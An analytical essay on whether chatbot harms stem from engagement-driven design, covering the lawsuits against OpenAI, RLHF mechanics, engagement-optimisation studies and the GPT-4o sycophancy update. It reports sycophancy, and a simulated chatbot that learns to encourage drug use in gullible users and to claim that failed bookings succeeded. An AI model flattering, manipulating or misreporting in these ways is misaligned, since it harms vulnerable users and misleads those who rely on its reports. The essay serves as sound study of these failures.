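# Do chatbot harms come from designing for engagement, and can outside incentives change the design?

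## The claim and the terms it uses

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model. A developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. People turn to chatbots for computer code and recipes, but also for company and advice about their health, money or marriages. In 2025 and 2026, a series of lawsuits in the United States blamed chatbots for serious harm to some of these people. The usual argument is that chatbots harm people because companies build them to keep people talking.

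The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes this claim in full. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked into conversations by any means", because longer use brings in subscriptions, training data and market value. It objects that the chatbot rarely tells users no, imitates empathy, refers to itself as "I" and keeps suggesting further things to talk about. Eight more states sued in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the attorneys general cite the models' flattery and mimicry of emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. In a private suit, a woman calls her psychotic break "the foreseeable result of design choices", according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. OpenAI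 replied to the states that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The accusations are all allegations by parties to lawsuits, not findings.

### Three claims

The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The design claim is that chatbots' harmful behaviour comes from how developers design and train them. If it is true, a differently built chatbot would have behaved differently with the same user.

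The motive claim is that developers made those design choices to raise engagement. Transcripts can't settle this, because they show what a chatbot did and not why its maker built it that way. The evidence is mostly inside companies. In August 2025, three former US consumer protection officials asked in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* whether any company had tested flattering against non-flattering versions to see which kept more users or sold more paid accounts, and whether executives' pay depended on user growth or daily messages. States are now trying to compel answers. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

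The incentive claim is that changing what developers stand to gain or lose would change the design. An external incentive is a cost or reward from outside the company, for instance from courts, legislatures, customers or insurers. This claim does not depend on the motive claim. A company that made its chatbot flattering by accident will still fix it if the flaw becomes expensive enough, while a company that did so on purpose may keep the design and pay the fine if engagement earns more. In either case, incentives can make the design safer only if a safer design exists and is practical.

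Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and it does not establish the motive claim. The message could come from the user or the chatbot, and a user who declares love probably meant to stay anyway. Even if the romance did lengthen the conversation, that would not show whether anyone at the company wanted it to.

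### Sycophancy, engagement and companionship

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, so agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Early work concerned facts and opinions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea from models that repeat back a user's preferred answer to the definition popularised by Sharma and colleagues, in which a model matches the user's beliefs over the truth. Cheng and colleagues later proposed social sycophancy, which is sycophancy towards a person's actions, perspective or self-image, such as a chatbot taking a user's side when they describe a quarrel with a sister.

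Researchers measure sycophancy and its effects in different ways, which makes headline figures hard to compare. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but only 14.7% of cases involved a new error, in which the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The choice of comparison also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, and two of its studies added a third that argued back, because being challenged may have effects of its own.

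Engagement means how much and how often people use a product. Typical measures are daily users, the share who return after a week and the length of conversations. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about sports data. After its developers improved it, questions per user rose to 1.36 times the earlier level, the share of users returning on the seventh day to 2.39 times, and the share of sessions with three or more questions to 1.50 times. The comparison was between July and October, so the sporting calendar may have contributed to the rise. A chatbot that fostered dependence could produce the same figures. Rising engagement is therefore weak evidence of harm without other evidence of why people came back.

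Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing training signals, features or releases because they raise engagement. The word "because" carries the motive claim.

A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. This includes general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended.

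### The direct and the indirect route

Commercial interest could shape a chatbot's behaviour in two ways. On the direct route, developers train the chatbot to increase engagement or use engagement to decide whether to release it. On the indirect route, they train it on approval, meaning people's judgements of which response is better, and the behaviour people approve of happens to increase engagement too.

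The best description of the direct route comes from Meta, which took it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics" when it developed the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions and released eight to the public. It ran a seven-day A/B test on each release, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. Seven of the eight raised engagement, and the largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% in what it calls depth.

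Engagement is measured across many users, so Meta's team could not train on it directly and instead trained models to stand in for it. The main one was a preference model, which learns from people's choices between responses and then scores new ones. Here, trained annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. Other models predicted what a user would do next. To pick training examples, the team used two of these, which predicted a thumbs-up and another message within ten minutes. So even the direct route relies on human approval. It counts as direct because Meta chose the approval signal to stand for engagement and then checked the result against real use.

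Engagement can also influence a chatbot's design later, when a company decides which version to ship. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, built a tool at Meta that predicts how a candidate version of an assistant will do in an A/B test. The tool relies on a classifier that estimates whether a user will come back within six hours. Meta used it to choose among partly trained models and to tune system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the tool never predicted a rise where engagement significantly fell, or the reverse. The team selected versions by predicted engagement but did not use the classifier as a training objective. A return within six hours gets the same label whether the user got excellent help or got poor help and needs to try again.

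Both papers come from the same company, and *CharacterFlywheel* is about characters for entertainment and social chat, which Nie and colleagues contrast with assistants built to be knowledgeable and truthful. The papers show that engagement optimisation happens, but they are not evidence about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

The indirect route doesn't require anyone to want longer conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models built around users' well-being, argues that preference labels usually cover a single session. A person compares two responses and picks the one that feels better in the moment, which is often the one that offers agreement or reassurance. Training then makes such responses more common. The effect on engagement comes afterwards. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, summarised in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people rated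 sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again.

The two routes can merge when a company gets a flattering model by accident, notices that people use it more, and keeps it. *Position* points to usage-based pricing and retention goals as pressures in the same direction, while few developers measure how users fare over months. The difference between the routes still matters for remedies. A rule against using engagement as a target would close the direct route but leave the indirect one open, because approval data would still reward flattery.

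### The alleged harms

The complaints and studies describe several kinds of harm:

- bad advice, including dangerous medical advice and wrong tax advice
- weakened judgement, as when Cheng and colleagues found, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), that flattering models left people surer they were right and less willing to repair a conflict
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, sometimes in place of other people
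- delusions that the chatbot confirms and elaborates
- self-harm and suicide, and in some complaints violence against others

Some items on such lists are unrelated to engagement. The Florida Attorney General, for example, also complains that ChatGPT invented court cases that lawyers then cited. This is a serious fault, but it is hard to see how it would keep people talking to the chatbot, and a chatbot with no commercial purpose would probably have it too.

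Harm also has to be measured against a baseline. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The claim about design depends on the second comparison, which is harder to make because someone has to specify the better design.

### Rival explanations

Three other accounts fit many of the same facts.

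One alternative explanation is that sycophancy is an unintended by-product of training. In that case, the design claim is true but the motive claim is false. We would then expect sycophancy to appear even in models whose makers gain little from longer use, and we would expect developers to treat it as a defect and spend money to remove it.

Another explanation is that safeguards fail in long conversations. A model may respond well to a single message about suicide and badly after several hundred messages. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, cite research in which the context of a conversation increased sycophancy, and note that the AI developer Anthropic lists long conversation among six warning signs. If this explanation is right, harm should occur mostly late in conversations, and the same model should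 pass short tests. The engagement argument could still be partly right, because any feature that lengthens conversations exposes more people to the model when its safeguards are weakest. Some people in the study of delusional spirals exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

The last is prior vulnerability, meaning that people already in trouble turn to chatbots and the trouble would have come anyway. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This makes it harder to infer harm from the unhappiness of heavy users. But an average over many adolescents can hide severe harm to a few, and a user's vulnerability does not clear the designer if a better chatbot would have left the same person less badly off.

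### How users explain it

ChatGPT users disagree about why it flatters people. Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum independent of OpenAI, for 73 words and phrases related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 users in the second half of 2025, and found three main explanations for the flattery.

Some users called sycophancy a by-product of training. They blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people or a preference model rate highly, and argued that raters reward agreement. Others attributed it to the human writing that models learn from. Many believed that OpenAI had made a business decision to keep users and subscribers. One quoted a system prompt instructing GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, to match the user's "vibe", and another compared the design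 to social media. A last group held users responsible, either because the model mirrors whatever a person brings to it or because everyone's taste for praise gradually shapes it.

The study can't show who is right, since forum users do not see training data or internal memos. Noshin and colleagues call the users' explanations folk theories. They estimated how common each theme was by matching words, and they warn that Reddit users are younger, more Western and more tech-savvy than the public. The quoted system prompt doesn't settle the question either, because the same passage also says the conversation should feel natural. One reader can take it as a way to keep users talking, and another as an attempt at good manners.

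The study also suggests that some users want sycophantic chatbots. About 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concern. Some people said the chatbot's validation got them through a crisis. A company could cite them to argue that it was giving users what they asked for.

### The causal chain

Knox and colleagues present their account of companion chatbots as a graph that runs from causes, such as commercial incentives and badly chosen training objectives, through traits of the chatbot to harms. They treat every arrow as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The argument about engagement can take the same form, with approval and revenue as alternative starting points, because either could produce a flattering chatbot without the other.

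1. People approve of responses that agree with them or comfort them, and developers train models on that approval.
2. Developers earn more when people use a chatbot more, and they let measures of use influence which versions and features they release.
3. The resulting chatbots flatter users and act as companions more than chatbots built for accuracy and users' long-term interests would.
4. People talk to these chatbots for longer, return more often and sometimes become attached.
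5. Flattery, long use and attachment change what some people believe and do.
6. Some of those people end up worse off than they would have been with a better-designed chatbot, or with none.
7. Costs or rewards from outside lead developers to change the design, and fewer people come to harm.

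## How training on human approval produces flattery

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers to sample requests. In preference training, of which RLHF is the best-known form, the developer adjusts it towards answers that people like better. Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily.

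### RLHF step by step

1. Raters see a prompt with two replies and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a preference model, which gives each reply a score r. It assumes that a rater picks reply A over reply B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean 50%. Fitting makes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible across all the comparisons. The loss is large when the rejected reply has the higher score.
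3. The developer trains the chatbot to maximise its average score minus β times its divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily movement counts against it. Without this penalty, the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well.

The best possible solution to step 3 has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

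Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, π_ref is the starting model and π* is the trained one. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When β is small, small differences in score have large effects on these probabilities.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the chatbot can only agree or correct the user. The starting model gives each reply half the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, so the preference model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the penalty for departing from the starting model has weight β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^10, or about 58. The trained chatbot then agrees about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons.

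The result depends on β and on the starting model. At β = 1, the chatbot would agree 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred agreement. A model that agreed in one reply out of a thousand before training would agree in about 5% of replies afterward, even with β = 0.1.

Real training is more complicated than the example. A chatbot can give countless replies that differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as agreement, and raters respond to all of these. Preference models learn from a limited number of comparisons and make errors. Training usually stops short of the optimum. The example also assumes the same 60% preference on every topic, but raters may want agreement about a marriage and correction about a drug dose.

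*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of the result. At the optimum, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is a reply's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If training changes the model only slightly, comparing average scores is enough. Agreement can have the lower average score even when raters prefer it in most pairs of replies, because strong preferences count for more. For example, if raters prefer agreement 55 to 45 in nine pairs but prefer correction 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average score favours correction.

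The team then checked how often publicly available preference models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or objection. For each one, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the models. The replies endorsing the error had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Next, they had a chatbot draft several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drafting more replies made sycophancy more common on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less common where they favoured correction. Training a chatbot on these scores can therefore make it more flattering on a large minority of questions, even if it becomes more honest on most.

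### Combining several signals

Developers can train a chatbot on a weighted sum of several scores. The weights can determine whether it agrees with users or corrects them.

Suppose expert graders score the correcting reply 0.3 higher than the agreeing reply, while scores from user feedback put the agreeing reply 0.5 ahead. If user feedback has weight w and the graders have weight 1 − w, the agreeing reply's overall lead is 0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3, which is positive when w is above 0.375. With β = 0.1 and the same 50/50 start, the chatbot agrees 27% of the time at w = 0.25 and 73% of the time at w = 0.5.

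The developer changed only the weights between those two versions, perhaps to make the chatbot more responsive to its users. The graders' and users' opinions stayed the same. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, saying that a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

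### What raters prefer

The mechanism only produces flattery if raters favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in data that Anthropic had used to train its models. They took 15,000 pairs of replies in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

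No feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. In the two-reply example, a six-point shift, to a 56 to 44 preference for agreement, would be enough to produce a chatbot that agrees 92% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that argued for the mistake with replies that corrected it. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the preference for flattery, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while the team had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score. When the corrections explained the mistake, the preference model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred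 the truth overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Those crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's misconception, and a user who holds the misconception may be less willing to reward a correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens with thumbs-up buttons.

A rater may have good reason to prefer a reply that agrees with the user, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The model's judgements matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time. They applied this method to three public preference datasets,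 including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also used.

| Preference data | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

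The last column shows how much more often the more agreeable reply was chosen than the less agreeable one when the grader judged a claim about morals or relationships invalid. Overall, the lean towards agreement was small, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

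They do weaken it, but a weak preference can still matter. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, a model may still learn a general habit of agreeing even if agreement was rewarded mostly for good reasons. The largest gap appeared where social sycophancy is harmful, among ordinary users judging replies to bad moral claims. Annotators recruited to represent diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable replies to the same kind of claim. The preference for flattery therefore depends on whom a developer asks and how.

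Replacing human raters with an automated judge does not necessarily remove flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using grading instructions written by another model. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

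### Training on what users do

A company can also train on users' behavior instead of raters' judgments. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this at Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a reward model on chat logs to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply or press the button asking for a different one. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it draft four replies to each message and send the one the reward model scored highest.

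A 30-day A/B test compared three versions of the reward model with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests at Chai, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The experiment is strong evidence that training on engagement raises engagement, and Meta's later tests on its own AI characters had the same result. It is much weaker evidence about flattery, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement, dependence or well-being, and a more entertaining storyteller would produce the same gains. Retention also did not simply follow conversation length. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace raised retention twice as much as prolonging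 the conversation did, so the larger gain seems to have come from improving the product rather than trapping its users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how training on user feedback could lead to harm. The study took a small Meta model that already had safety training and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In another, a user asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

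In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users independent people who rewarded sound advice, and the rest gullible or over-dependent people who rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while it advised everyone else properly. It did this even when the descriptions of these users did not call them gullible.

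The RLHF formula helps explain why a chatbot can learn to flatter even when only 2% of users reward flattery over honest advice. The optimum applies to each prompt separately, so if a conversation reveals what kind of person is writing, training can push the chatbot towards flattery with one user and honesty with another. Ratings from the other 98% of users then do little to prevent the flattery.

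The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gullible scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

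Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would respond, so their experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many real people would.

### Sycophancy before preference training

These experiments show that preference training can cause sycophancy, but not how much of the sycophancy in ordinary chatbots it causes. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a text more because the user liked it, then increased during that training. But when the team used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy decreased.

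Newer studies compare copies of open models that developers saved at each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on three measures: dropping correct answers under pressure, agreeing with opinions, and social sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning often raised it far more. For example, Tülu 3's social sycophancy score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% with supervised fine-tuning, and was 73.7% after preference training.

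The 92% figure overstates how much of Tülu 3's sycophancy was present before preference training. A model that agrees and disagrees equally often scores 50% on the opinion test, so only agreement above 50% counts as sycophancy. By that measure, Tülu 3's sycophancy before preference training was already 83% of its level afterward.

A more serious problem is that a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training. Human approval could therefore have shaped the smaller models indirectly, through the answers they imitated. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the commercial developers do not publish their training recipes. The three fine-tuned models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters.

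Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage of training at which sycophancy arises depends on the kind of sycophancy. They tested 13 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from five model lines. In one test, they put a wrong suggestion before a multiple-choice question. Straight after pre-training, every model gave the suggestion some weight, and gave it more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This tendency evidently comes from the ordinary text used in pre-training.

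In the other test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Models fresh from pre-training mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint changed its answer more often than the pre-trained model it came from, even on questions where the two had been equally confident. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made the problem worse in the OLMo 2 models and better in the Tülu 3 models. The difference between the two tests explains much of the earlier disagreement, since studies that found sycophancy in pre-trained models had mostly used the first.

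The largest study of this kind, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), qualifies that division. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They showed each model a short moral story and a verdict they had written in the model's name, then added a user's objection. In most lines, models gave way to the user before fine-tuning or preference training had begun. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pre-training, when its developers introduced data resembling instructions and answers. Models may abandon a verdict written for them more easily than their own, which could be why Huang and Cai found more sycophancy in pre-trained models than Yao and colleagues did.

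Later training changed the average amount of yielding by a median of 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. It also largely determined which questions a model yielded on, and two models built from the same pre-trained base often yielded on different ones. The checkpoint taken after a model's own preference training best predicted where the released version would yield. Which users get bad advice can therefore change even when the average score barely moves.

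In small open models, most of the measurable sycophancy is present before preference training. No study has been able to run the same test on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A developer that weights user feedback heavily could still add much more sycophancy during preference training, as the simulated therapy chatbot shows.

### Intent or by-product

Very little of this evidence suggests that developers want chatbots to flatter people. In the worked example, the developer wants a chatbot that people like and gets one that rarely corrects them. *Position* calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode" and adds that later regret or a damaged friendship is hard to trace back to one reply, so developers cannot easily train on such outcomes.

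The open models also offer a rough test of the by-product explanation. OLMo and Tülu come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with little to gain from keeping people talking, yet they are still sycophantic. These models were trained partly on the output of commercial ones, which weakens the test, but it still suggests that a company can end up with a flattering chatbot without trying to make one.

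Yang and colleagues argue that their results move responsibility from users to developers, because developers choose the data for pre-training and fine-tuning. This supports the design claim, since different data would probably have produced a different chatbot. It does not support the motive claim and, if anything, suggests that the pursuit of approval explains less of ordinary sycophancy. Irvine and colleagues did state a commercial aim of keeping users coming back, but they left open whether flattery helped achieve it.

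Flattery can be foreseeable even if developers don't intend it. They have had good reason to check for it since October 2023, when Anthropic's researchers published their findings on preference data. The check also takes fairly little work. Before training the chatbot, a developer can write agreeing and correcting replies to the same mistaken claims, as Shapira and colleagues did, and see which ones its preference model scores higher. A company that ran this check, saw that flattery scored higher and released the chatbot unchanged would have knowingly accepted the flattery.

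## Revenue, usage targets and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody is thinking about money, but commercial pressure could make the flattery worse or discourage a company from removing it. The strength of that pressure depends on how the company earns money, because longer conversations are not always profitable.

### When longer use pays

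OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, advertising, contracts with businesses, and fees from developers who build its models into their products. Every reply uses computing power, so the value of an extra message to OpenAI depends on who sends it.

Developers pay by usage, so each request brings in money. A subscriber on a flat plan pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, so extra messages add costs without directly adding revenue. They can still increase profit indirectly if people who use the chatbot more are less likely to cancel.

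ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan, costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose that answering a subscriber's messages costs $3 a month and that 10% of subscribers cancel each month. Ignoring ads, the average subscriber stays ten months and yields 10 × ($8 − $3) = $50. If a friendlier chatbot increased use by a fifth, raising the monthly cost to $3.60, but cut cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber would stay 12.5 months and yield 12.5 × ($8 − $3.60) = $55. If people talked more but cancelled as often as before, the yield would fall to $44. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions therefore gains from keeping subscribers longer, while extra use by itself only adds to its costs.

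Without ads, OpenAI loses money on every message from a free user. It lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. Whether ads cover the cost of a long conversation depends on the ad price. ChatGPT's first ads cost $60 per thousand views, or six cents each, according to PPC Land. Within two months, a leaked sales document offered them for as little as $15 per thousand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. Suppose one reply in ten carries an ad and each reply costs 0.3 cents to produce. Replies would earn an average of 0.6 cents at the launch price, so longer conversations would make money, but only 0.15 cents at the lower price, so longer conversations would lose money.

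By August 2026, most advertisers were paying for clicks or results such as sales. Users may well click on an ad during a conversation about kitchen equipment, but probably won't during a long one about loneliness. OpenAI's rules also keep ads away from health and mental health topics. Ad revenue therefore gives OpenAI little direct reason to prolong the conversations that feature in the lawsuits, although a lonely user who returns every day will sometimes shop too. An OpenAI executive said 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*.

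User growth is valuable even before it brings profits, because investors pay for profits they expect later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in late 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. That is $625 per weekly user. The figure is crude, since investors were also paying for OpenAI's research and business customers, but it explains why a company would want more users even while it loses money on many of them.

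### Advertising and the promise about time spent

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web. OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026 and began showing them in the United States on 9 February, only on the free and Go plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. It also reports that over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

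The latest revenue figure is from early December, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that ads were earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). This rate projects recent income over twelve months, so a shopping peak inflates it. Even so, it is only about $2.50 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from a Go subscription.

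When it announced the ads, OpenAI promised to keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not to show them to users it knew or predicted to be under 18. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that OpenAI would find this promise harder to keep than the others.

The promise also covers time spent, but not the number of daily users or how often people return. OpenAI could keep it and still choose the version of ChatGPT that brings the most people back the next day, which in the subscription example is the version that earns more. The announcement also gives outsiders no measure for checking whether OpenAI is keeping the promise.

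Critics worry more that advertising will affect the answers themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI uses separate systems to choose ads and write replies. This makes advertisers less likely to influence a particular answer, but OpenAI could still consider user numbers when it decides which model to release.

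Advertising revenue can't directly explain the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because ChatGPT didn't have ads until nine months later. Subscriptions and user growth were already important to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's account of the update

OpenAI published a short explanation within days of withdrawing the update and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it every few months by testing many small changes separately and combining the successful ones. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored the model's replies on several criteria, including whether they were correct, safe and helpful, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

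The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

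The update then went through four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- Expert staff talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that it felt slightly off.
- A small share of users tried it in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

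None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI used such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so if users were rewarding flattery, a more flattering model would score better on the test. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against the company's principles.

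OpenAI chose to release the update despite those testers' impressions, citing "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later said this was the wrong call.

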